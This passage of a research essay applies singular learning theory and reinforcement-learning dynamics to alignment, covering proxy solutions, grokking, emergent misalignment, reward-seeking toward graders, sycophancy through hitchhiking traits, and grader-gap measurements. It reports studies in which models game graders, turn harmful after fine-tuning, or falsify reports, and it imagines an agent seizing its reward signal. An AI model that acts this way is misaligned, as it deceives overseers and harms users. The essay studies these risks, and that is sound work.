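Even on the right subset, next-token loss only measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. A pretrained model that has read both honest and dishonest answers can achieve a low loss on both by inferring from the context which kind of writer produced them. We therefore can't tell from its loss on honest answers which kind it will give when it acts as an assistant. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards whichever of these answers earn a higher reward, a quantity that the scaling law doesn't forecast.

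## Free energy and phase transitions between solutions

When several solutions have the same loss, scaling laws do not predict which one training will reach. Statistical physics ranks solutions by both how well they fit the data and how much of parameter space they occupy.

### Training as random sampling

Suppose that training, instead of following the slope of the loss, picked the parameters w at random with probability

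p(w) ∝ φ(w) e^(−nL(w))

Here L is the average loss on n training examples, and φ is the prior, the probability of each setting before any data. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution, with the loss as the energy and 1/n as the temperature. A system that has settled into this distribution is at equilibrium. A language model's loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so the same formula is Bayes' rule for updating on evidence, and statisticians call the result the posterior.

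To compare two kinds of solution, one adds up the probability over the region U of parameter space that each occupies. The free energy of a region is

F(U) = −ln ∫_U φ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

The region with the lower free energy F is more probable. A low loss reduces F, but so does a large volume, so a large region of slightly worse solutions can be more probable than a small region of better ones.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how F behaves as n grows. In his singular learning theory, the region around a solution with loss L has

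F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where λ is the local learning coefficient. The second term comes from volume. With n examples, one cannot reliably distinguish parameters whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The solution therefore effectively fills all the nearby space where the extra loss is below ε = 1/n. That volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, which is n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ ln n.

λ acts as an effective complexity. If the data pin down all d parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each parameter can move by about √ε, and λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a direction in which it does not rise at all adds nothing. Neural networks have many such directions.

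Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, calculated λ for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. On addition modulo p, each neuron has 3p weights. Scaling up its incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing ones to match leaves the output unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions change the output. Each distinct neuron then adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, or 145 for p = 97, unless the network is so wide that its neurons become redundant. Solutions that need fewer distinct neurons therefore have a lower λ.

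### A proxy that wins until example 117,000

Suppose a simple proxy solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended solution, but a λ that is lower by 10. The proxy has the lower free energy as long as

0.001 n < 10 ln n

The two sides are equal at about n = 117,000.

| Examples | Cost of the proxy's worse fit | Cost of the intended solution's complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | about 5 × 10³⁵ to 1 for the proxy |
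| 110,000 | 110 | 116.1 | about 440 to 1 for the proxy |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | roughly even |
| 125,000 | 125 | 117.4 | about 2,100 to 1 for the intended solution |

Both solutions exist unchanged throughout. Only their probabilities change, mostly within a few thousand examples. This is a phase transition driven by the amount of data, much like the switch from positional to semantic attention. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n. If those favoured the proxy by 5, the switch would come about 5,500 examples later.

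Halving the gap in loss roughly doubles the number of examples needed. If the proxy never fails in training, the gap is zero and the preference for the simpler solution only grows with more data. The result was similar in deep linear networks, though for other reasons: an imperfect proxy delayed learning of the intended cue, and a perfect one blocked it.

λ does not always separate the candidates, however. In the six-cue cat example, all the weightings with zero loss lie on one flat surface with λ = 1/2, so the choice among them depends on the prior. If the prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, a weighting drawn from the posterior classifies the cat off its cushion correctly 51 per cent of the time.

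### The alignment claim

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, use this rule to make an argument about alignment. They argue that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the data. The data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the structure that forms inside the model, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Developers control the data and care about the behaviour, but do not understand the steps between.

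This might be dangerous because, as the worked example shows, a simpler behaviour with a slightly higher loss can be preferred when data are limited, even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be complex, with many edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters than the intended behaviour. They add that compressing a model for use on a phone also trades accuracy for simplicity, which could increase the risk.

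They propose two lines of research. One would ground the interpretation of a model's internal structure in statistics. The other, which they call patterning, would choose training data to produce a desired structure. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning is harder to analyze, because the model's own actions affect the data it learns from.

The theorem shows that the danger is possible, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured for values or objectives. The fault on one token in a million raises the average loss by 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. If a trillion training tokens count as independent examples, this raises the free energy by 5 million, and equilibrium would favour keeping the fault only if correcting it raised λ by more than about 180,000. With 6,000 examples, a difference of just 10 in λ outweighs a loss gap of up to 0.0145. The danger therefore looks greater for small fine-tuning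 sets, which developers often use for alignment, than for behaviour that pretraining data cover heavily. This comparison is rough because in fine-tuning the pretrained model effectively supplies the prior, and nobody knows its shape.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Grokking is the best-studied case of a network appearing to switch between solutions. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small transformers learning modular arithmetic soon memorise their training examples but at first do badly on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples rises abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

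Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treated this as an equilibrium problem. One of their models is a network with a single hidden layer, learning from a "teacher" function that depends on only one direction w* in the input. The function has a linear part and a weaker cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and the teacher's direction,

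Φ = w·w*

With d inputs, the probability of finding a neuron at overlap Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), for a function S that they derived. When data are scarce or the training noise is high, S has a single lowest point at Φ = 0, and all the neurons fluctuate around it. With more data or less noise, two more points, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become equally low. These points are already far from Φ = 0 when this happens, which makes the transition first-order, like the condensation of steam. At first only some of the neurons move to the new points, as droplets of water form within the steam, and with still more data all of them move.

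To test this, Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, beginning with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. They trained the networks with noisy gradient descent and weight decay until they reached equilibrium. The measured distribution of Φ agreed with the theory on both sides of the transition, more closely in larger networks. As the researchers lowered the noise, the networks started to learn the cubic part at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the onset was sharper at larger sizes. The networks learned it from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need roughly 500,000.

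For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically. The network's error falls by about 30 per cent over the range of noise in which old and new neurons coexist. The predicted weights have the same wave-like form that Gromov found in earlier experiments.

This is strong evidence for a first-order transition at equilibrium, but it explains grokking less directly. The transition occurs as the noise, the data or the width changes, while grokking happens suddenly during a single training run. To simplify the calculation, Rubin and colleagues also replaced sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. This removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, though in separate runs with finite datasets they found the same feature learning along with a gap.

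Free energy is also hard to reconcile with the delay before generalization. If the memorised and the general solution both have almost no training loss, the one with the lower λ should be preferred from the start. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to identify the statistically preferred solution, and attribute the timing to the training dynamics. In their experiments, estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalization.

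### Does gradient descent reach equilibrium?

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) challenge the first-order account most directly in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*. They measured how much of a small transformer's parameter space lies at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, on arithmetic modulo 67. A first-order transition should have a low-volume bottleneck between memorising and generalising, but they found none. In their account, training reduces the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck far from equilibrium, as a liquid cooled too fast becomes a glass, and generalisation is the slow relaxation that follows. They also built an optimiser that seeks out large volumes of parameter space, and it nearly eliminated the delay between memorising and generalising.

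A later study, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports a phase transition but does not settle its type. They point out that one steep training curve is weak evidence, because a smooth change can also look steep. In a real phase transition, the change sharpens as the system grows. They used the modulus p as the system size and trained the same small transformer with 50 seeds for each combination of p and training fraction. Their order parameter compares the variance of the internal representations along the five directions where it is largest with the variance along all the others.

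The change sharpened as p increased. Curves for different sizes crossed at nearly the same point, when the training set contained about 40 per cent of all possible sums. Fluctuations between seeds kept growing with p instead of levelling off, which counts against a smooth change. At the largest sizes, one statistic suggested a first-order transition, but the seeds did not split into the two distinct groups that would be expected if two phases coexisted. These results describe only the end of training, so they don't rule out glassy dynamics earlier on.

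For alignment, the type of transition matters less than whether ordinary training reaches equilibrium at all. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive a case in which it does. They consider networks whose output does not depend on the overall length of the weight vector, which resemble networks with normalization layers. They assume small steps, and Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction along which the output can change. Training then settles into a distribution proportional to

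e^(−L/T)

where the temperature T increases with the learning rate and the noise. In experiments on real networks, the spread of the weights changed with the learning rate and weight decay as the theory predicts.

However, real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than others. The temperature T in this result also depends on the training settings, whereas in the Bayesian formula it is 1/n. Applying the worked example to such a network would mean replacing n with 1/T, so the switch would occur at 1/T = 117,000 rather than at 117,000 examples.

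Even a system with the right equilibrium may take too long to reach it. The time needed to cross a barrier of height B grows roughly as e^(B/T). Suppose that in the worked example every path from the proxy to the intended solution passes through weights whose loss is 0.0005 higher than the proxy's. At T = 1/117,000, the barrier multiplies the waiting time by about e^58, or 10²⁵. Training could then stay at the proxy long after the intended solution's free energy had become lower than the proxy's. Conversely, in the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, simple algorithms find clustered solutions that random sampling would almost never produce.

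Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that gradient descent need not find the most probable parameters, but they cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn regression in context. These models first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks. A posterior would make the same move as the amount of data n increased. This is encouraging, but in grokking the memorised solution comes first, so training for longer is not always like adding data. The equilibrium picture seems better at ranking solutions than at predicting when or whether training moves between them.

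### Measuring λ in language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights, move them a short distance with noisy gradient steps, and record the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby settings work about as well, so λ is low.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested estimates of λ on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proved that, for data a model can represent exactly, there is a code that describes the model and its data with an excess length of about λ ln n. A model with a higher λ should therefore be harder to compress. To test this, they stored the weights at lower and lower precision until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with higher estimates could be compressed less, and the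 relation was close to linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates reflect a real property of the models, though it doesn't show that their absolute values are right.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that with standard settings, the usual estimator's noisy steps moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The steps were therefore no longer sampling around the same solution. With settings strict enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the prior.

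Ji and colleagues developed a more careful measurement and used it to test whether the geometry of the loss reveals what a model's parts do. They studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets, and identified the circuit responsible by intervening on the model's parts. They then compared the effect of each of 144 components with the steepness of the loss around its weights, at 154 points in training. Changes in the two were related, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but much of the correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. They conclude that the geometry alone cannot identify the computation behind a change.

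This limits what λ can contribute to alignment. λ is a single number that measures how tightly the data constrain a solution, and two solutions with very different behaviour can have the same λ, as in the cat example. The usual reply is that the loss landscape contains much more information than λ. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) studies simple idealised computers whose internal structure is known exactly. It uses susceptibilities, a tool from statistical mechanics that measures how averages over nearby parameters respond to a small change in conditions, and shows that in some cases the loss near a machine encodes its structure. Recovering an unknown structure from a language model is much harder.

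### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a safety problem that looks like a phase transition. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, expressed a willingness to harm people when asked unrelated questions. If this change in behavior is a switch between two solutions, an order parameter might give warning of it.

Two 2025 studies pursued this idea. Arnold and Lörch divided the change in behaviour into phases. Alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total shift and degraded last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Turner and colleagues reduced the fine-tuning to an adapter that changes the model along a single direction, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The adapter's direction also rotated suddenly during training, so the rotation is a candidate order parameter.

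Later evidence on the timing is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Of the open models, only the two chat models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both training runs. Where misalignment appeared, it came late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40 with no measurable loss of alignment, but its alignment then fell sharply. One might expect this if two solutions perform the task about equally well and training reaches the aligned one first. But the timing varied between runs, and Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. Stopping early is a useful precaution whatever the explanation, and it preserved 93 per cent of task performance on average.

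The proposed order parameter did less well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The adapter rotated suddenly around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the change in misalignment, and the later phases showed no comparable rotation. They also found that an apparently instant recovery after 40 safe examples came largely from the safe answers being longer. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

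Another way to test the two-solution picture is to look for the missing solution, one that learns the narrow task and stays aligned elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach it with different learning schedules. They found no convincing run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, though such a solution might still exist that their schedules did not reach. They could also predict how badly a model would answer particular questions from its internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning, so what the model had already learned matters. None of these studies tests whether the change sharpens with size, as Bi and colleagues did for grokking, so for now "phase transition" is only a loose description of emergent misalignment.

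### Naming the alternatives

Rubin and colleagues could define their order parameter because they knew the teacher's direction. The worked example likewise started with two solutions and their values of λ. To apply free energy to a language model's objective, we would have to identify which region of parameter space corresponds to helping users and which to winning their approval, and nobody knows how to do that.

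A partial answer is to monitor geometry during training. An unexpected change in λ could help researchers decide when to inspect the model, and measurements of single components could help them decide where, without a list of candidates. Ji and colleagues see this kind of monitoring as a goal. It would miss differences in behaviour that don't change complexity, which may include differences in objective. If a model has already learned what helps users and what pleases them, a few weights might determine which of the two guides its actions. The two versions would then have nearly the same λ. They would also have the same loss if helping and pleasing always coincided in training, and free energy would give little reason to expect one over the other.

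## Equations for which traits reinforcement learning selects

Graders make mistakes, so pleasing users may earn slightly more reward than helping them. Reinforcement learning amplifies such differences, and a few simple equations describe how fast. The same equations apply to reward-seeking, where a model acts to score well with whatever grades it, regardless of what its users wanted.

### How a trait spreads

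In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and a grader gives each one a number called the reward. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that checks the result. Training then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model generates its own training data, a behaviour it never tries gets no reward.

A trait is a pattern that someone can mark as present or absent in an output, such as reasoning about the grader. Let p be the share of outputs with the trait, and Δ the extra reward that they earn on average compared with the others. The replicator equation, which biologists use for types competing in a population, gives

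dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

The log-odds of the trait, ln(p/(1 − p)), then grow at the constant rate Δ. A trait in 1 per cent of outputs has odds of 1 to 99. If it earns 0.1 more reward, it reaches 50 per cent after ln 99/0.1 ≈ 46 time units and 99 per cent after 92. (The learning rate sets the length of a time unit.)

For several competing strategies with fixed rewards rₖ, the solution is

pₖ(t) ∝ pₖ(0) e^(rₖt)

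This is a Gibbs distribution, like the one behind free energy, but over outputs instead of weights. The starting model serves as the prior, and longer training acts like lowering the temperature. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that each step has the same algebraic form as Bayes' rule, and that some policy-gradient training follows the replicator equation.

Plain policy gradient behaves differently. It changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the average reward. Suppose that a single parameter z, the log-odds, controls the trait. The average reward has slope p(1 − p)Δ with respect to z, so

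dz/dt = p(1 − p)Δ,  dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²Δ

The extra factor of p(1 − p) arises because training compares outputs that have the trait with outputs that lack it. If nearly all outputs lack it, there is little to compare. The table gives the time for a trait with Δ = 0.1 to reach 50 per cent.

| Starting share | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 133 |
| 1% | 46 | 1,082 |
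| 0.1% | 69 | 10,128 |

A higher learning rate would shorten all these times, so they are best compared within each column. Starting at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent makes the wait 1.5 times as long under the replicator equation and about nine times as long under plain policy gradient. Neither column is a forecast for a real training run, because a language model has billions of shared parameters and practical algorithms rescale their updates.

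The same effect makes the outcome depend more on the starting model. Suppose strategy A appears in 10 per cent of outputs and strategy B in 1 per cent, both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Under the replicator equation, A and B keep their ratio of ten to one and end at about 91 and 9 per cent. Under plain policy gradient with one parameter per strategy, A grows much faster than B because the model samples it more often. When A reaches 92 per cent, B is still at about 1 per cent.

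Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates these rich-get-richer dynamics. Geodesic studies the alignment-relevant properties that a model already has before heavy reinforcement learning, which it calls the pre-RL alignment checkpoint. If an honest strategy and a manipulative one earn equal reward, the equations suggest that a modest difference in their starting shares could determine which one survives.

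### The "Physics of RL" model

Δ is fixed in these calculations, but in real training the model also gets better at each strategy. The March 2026 post *Physics of RL* includes this improvement and the effect of learning in one environment (a training task with its own grader) on others. It analyzes when training should produce a reward-seeker, loosely defined as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across many environments and acts on that reasoning.

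This outcome isn't inevitable, since a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation and never represent reward. But the post notes that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in practice, and argues that it always helps in training if the model is capable enough and can infer what the grader rewards.

In each environment, let p be the probability that the model produces reward-seeking reasoning. The model's average reward is s if it does and ℓ if it doesn't:

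R = ps + (1 − p)ℓ

In the post, s is the reward-seeking skill and ℓ is the local skill. ℓ is called local because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. The difference s − ℓ is the skill gap. Both skills can improve up to the same maximum. Each improves faster the more often the model uses it, at a rate that also depends on a constant called its learnability.

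Applying plain policy gradient to R gives equations that fit this description. With a and b as the log-odds of s and ℓ, and α as the learnabilities,

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − ℓ)

da/dt = α_s p s(1 − s)

db/dt = α_ℓ (1 − p) ℓ(1 − ℓ)

Reward-seeking spreads while it earns more reward than the local skill, but the local skill keeps improving and may catch up before reward-seeking takes over. Reward-seeking can also start without an advantage and still take over because its skill improves much faster.

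For example, suppose reward-seeking already earns the maximum of 1, while the local skill starts at 0.5 with a learnability of 1. If 1 per cent of outputs start out reward-seeking, that share rises to only 1.06 per cent by the time the local skill reaches 0.99. So in a single environment, the model learns the task well while reward-seeking stays rare.

Now train on N environments in parallel. Suppose that an increase in reward-seeking in one environment produces half as large a push in every other, while local skills do not transfer at all. Reward-seeking then gets 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as much push in each environment, but each local skill still has to improve by itself. Here is how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to reach 50 per cent before the local skills reach 0.99:

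| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 36 |
| 0.1% | 359 |
| 0.01% | 3,583 |

*Physics of RL* calls this number the critical diversity. In its simulations, plotting the critical diversity against the starting share on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line, as in this table. This leads to the post's main hypothesis, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Starting with a model that rarely thinks about its grader would then only delay the problem, since enough diversity could make up for the low starting share.

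The hypothesis depends on reward-seeking transferring better than local skills. If local skills transferred just as well, both would speed up equally, and the share in the example would stop at 1.06 per cent however many environments there were. The straight line also depends on the training algorithm. If the log-odds of reward-seeking grew as in the replicator equation, the critical diversity would rise only with the logarithm of the initial rarity of reward-seeking.

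The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another, placing them at random points in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions and letting transfer weaken with distance. Reward-seeking again increases with diversity, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The slopes are similar for different arrangements of environments, which hints at universality. Only the slopes are informative, because the post calibrated the simulations to have similar critical diversities at one point.

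The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are doubtful. It treats each output as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfers linearly, and assumes that improving at a task without thinking about the grader does not help a model that does think about the grader. The last assumption probably overstates how hard reward-seeking is to learn, because someone who knows how to write good code can use that skill for any purpose.

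Commenters on the post raised a different problem, that the model ignores the resources each strategy requires. If learning a separate skill for every environment takes many resources, one general strategy should win even without an initial advantage. But if reward-seeking merely draws on local skills and adds extra reasoning, training should not favor it. Another commenter thought that context-specific drives might make the best strategies more obvious and so be easier to learn. These objections are hard to assess without measurements.

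To get such measurements, *Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small language models, because it considers existing large training runs too complicated. Researchers would set the skill gaps themselves. They would first train on single environments to check that larger gaps make reward-seeking spread faster, then test whether training on many environments lets reward-seeking win from a lower starting share.

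### Trait Selection Decomposition

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It is a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If developers know which pressure is spreading a misaligned trait, they can change that part of training instead of penalising the symptom.

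Apollo Research reports that experiments on several models and reinforcement-learning pipelines support the framework. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* makes a similar prediction, but without fixing the amount of compute.

In the worked example, training continued until the local skills were almost perfect, so using 36 environments meant far more total training than using one. If total compute is fixed instead, each local skill gets only a thirty-sixth of the training, while a strategy that transfers across environments still benefits from all of it. Variety can therefore favour the general strategy even when it adds no training.

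This would be awkward for developers, who use varied training because it teaches general skills. Honest problem-solving can transfer too, so the prediction doesn't imply that every general strategy learned this way is bad. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well.

### Traits that hitchhike

A trait can spread even if it doesn't affect the score, as long as it tends to appear in high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation George Price derived for evolution in 1970.

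Give every output a trait score σ, and let T be its average. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability, so that ω averages to 1. The new average of the trait is the old average weighted by ω. Subtracting the old average gives

ΔT = Cov(ω, σ) + E[ω Δσ]

The first term, selection, is positive if the step favours outputs with high trait scores. The second, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given output. It is zero for a trait scored from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait defined by the model's internal activations, because training may change how the model represents the trait.

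If the trait is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average ω between outputs with and without the trait. When that difference is proportional to Δ, this is the replicator equation again.

As an example of hitchhiking, suppose a model answers multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt includes someone's suggested answer. The grader rewards only correct answers. If the model gets 60 per cent right by itself and the suggestions are right 90 per cent of the time, following them earns 0.3 more reward on average, so the model learns to follow them more often. If the suggestions are right only 10 per cent of the time, following them earns 0.5 less, and the model learns to follow them less often. The suggestion is a proxy cue, like the cushion in the cat example. Even when suggestions are right 90 per cent of the time, the habit of following them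 should decline once the model's own arithmetic is more than 90 per cent accurate.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a half-billion-parameter language model, using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Training hints were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and each run had 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked how much the choice of hint changed its answers. The running total of the selection term closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

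In a simpler test with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, they could compute every term exactly. Traits that correlated positively with the quality of an action rose during training and those that correlated negatively fell, although the reward was the same in every case. They also tracked internal features in language models and trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero.

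These matches are a limited test because the Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any change from one set of probabilities to another. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* calls it an accounting relation. Soubki and colleagues showed that one can estimate its terms reliably from samples, which was not obvious for long texts. But they needed the model from both before and after each step to compute ω, so their experiments don't show that one can use the equation to forecast a training run.

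*Physics of RL*, by contrast, forecasts the end of training but needs skills, learnabilities and transfers that nobody has measured in a large model. A developer could take a middle course by collecting samples before a training run, labelling a trait that they worry about, and checking whether it correlates with reward. This would show which traits training is likely to favour at first, though it would not give ω exactly, because an update also affects outputs that the model did not sample.

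Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring such traits throughout training, and suggest hitchhiking as one mechanism for emergent misalignment.

### Measuring reward-seeking

Testing predictions about reward-seeking requires a way to measure it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing what models believe about their graders and checking whether their behaviour changes too. Counting how often a model reasons about its grader may not measure reward-seeking accurately, because models can act on beliefs they don't write down, and their written reasoning doesn't always match what they do.

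Two copies of the same model were each trained on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In the first set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python), while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second set reverses both preferences. The grader gap is how often the copy trained on the first set uses list comprehensions minus how often the other copy does. If the first copy uses them in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points towards the graders' preference.

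The two opposed preferences are important because, if the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model might have adopted it because it assumed that users shared it, or just because the documents mentioned list comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they tested conflicts between users, the developer and a fictional EU regulation, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed small. The change therefore seems specific to graders rather than a general increase in deference to authority.

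The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what the model believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

They also checked the method on models with known dispositions. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading had a gap of 86 points, versus 33 for the original. Three more models, trained to flatter one each of the user, the grader and the developer, showed the largest gaps in favour of the party they were trained to flatter on a set of short Python tasks.

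This is fairly strong evidence that reward-seeking grew during one training run. It does not test the prediction about variety, because the late checkpoints had trained for longer than the early ones and nobody varied the number of environments separately. Højmark and colleagues also cite a related finding from Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Awareness is not reward-seeking, but the finding suggests that the relevant reasoning isn't always extremely rare.

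A first attempt to reproduce the trend in another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The study was a training-course project and tested only one family of models, so it does little to undermine the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all such training produces reward-seekers.

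The toy model could fit both results, because Olmo 3 might have started with less reasoning about graders, gained less from it, or trained in too few environments. But if the model can fit either result after the fact, neither supports it much. A better test would be to measure these quantities first, then predict which of two training runs will produce the larger grader gap.

### Labels, origins and motives

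All of these equations depend on how an observer divides outputs into those with and without a trait. Suppose that half of the outputs labelled "reasons about the grader" initially use an approach that earns 0.3 more reward than other outputs, and half use one that earns 0.1 less. The average advantage is 0.1, so if the trait starts at 1 per cent of outputs, the replicator equation predicts that it will take 46 time units to reach 50 per cent. It actually takes about 18, because the more successful approach soon accounts for most of the outputs with the trait. The equation works if it is applied to each approach separately, which requires the observer to know that there are two.

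*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests that current descriptions of language models may be holding back alignment research, and that better ones might more closely match what training changes. Betley defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside a model that influences its actions. Training could strengthen one pattern and weaken another even if observers would give their outputs the same label.

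The equations also do not explain where traits come from. If p starts at zero, it stays at zero. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but in practice a rare trait may never be sampled. If a trait appears once in a billion outputs and training samples a million, the chance that the grader ever scores it is about one in a thousand. A trait that is never sampled can spread only through its similarity to something more common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should pay attention to which motivations a model tries out, because the reward can only evaluate those.

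*Select and Improve* (2026) provides some evidence that starting strategies matter. In its experiments, reinforcement learning often selected among strategies already in the pretraining data, and could assign different strategies to different problems. Improvement within a given strategy sometimes contributed less to progress than selection did. Selection corresponds to changes in p, and improvement to changes in s and ℓ. Predicting the result would require a theory of pretraining that supplies the starting values, and none exists for language models.

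Motives are harder to observe than outputs. A model might write an honest report because it values honesty or because it thinks the grader values honesty. If both motives lead to the same text, they earn the same reward, and labels based on the text cannot distinguish them. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) discusses inoculation prompting, a method whose success depends on this distinction. Developers give a model instructions under which exploiting a grader counts as obeying the user, and hope that training then strengthens obedience instead of reward-seeking. Puria warns that training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and merely tie it to certain environments, and thinks researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.

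The grader gap improves on labelling text because it tests what causes the behaviour, but it does not show why a model cares about its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or wants to protect some other goal from further training. A model protecting another goal could be more dangerous if it stops cooperating once it no longer expects to be retrained.

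Reward-seeking and bad outcomes can occur separately. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined an agent rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise, or suggest sensible routines as its designers intended. The post's author replied that a reward-seeker could also suggest sensible routines. In a situation without a grader, it might ask what a good grader would want and act well. An agent could also force its user to exercise without having thought about its grader. Højmark and colleagues give a milder case, in which a model has learned to skip difficult software tests out of habit. The model exploits its grader but is not a reward-seeker by their definition.

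## Whether coarse theories can describe a trained system's objectives

None of these theories derives an objective from a description of training; the trait equations start from labels that an observer supplies. Researchers disagree about whether the theories are too new to derive objectives or describe networks at a level where objectives don't appear.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into levels. They liken learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the search for the features and circuits behind a trained network's behaviour) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They compare these levels to David Marr's levels for any computing system, which are the physical machinery, the procedure it follows, and what it computes. An abacus and a pocket calculator can work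 out the same sum, and knowing how a transistor switches is not enough to tell which sum it is.

They accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, because meaningful functions are hard to write as mathematics. For example, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

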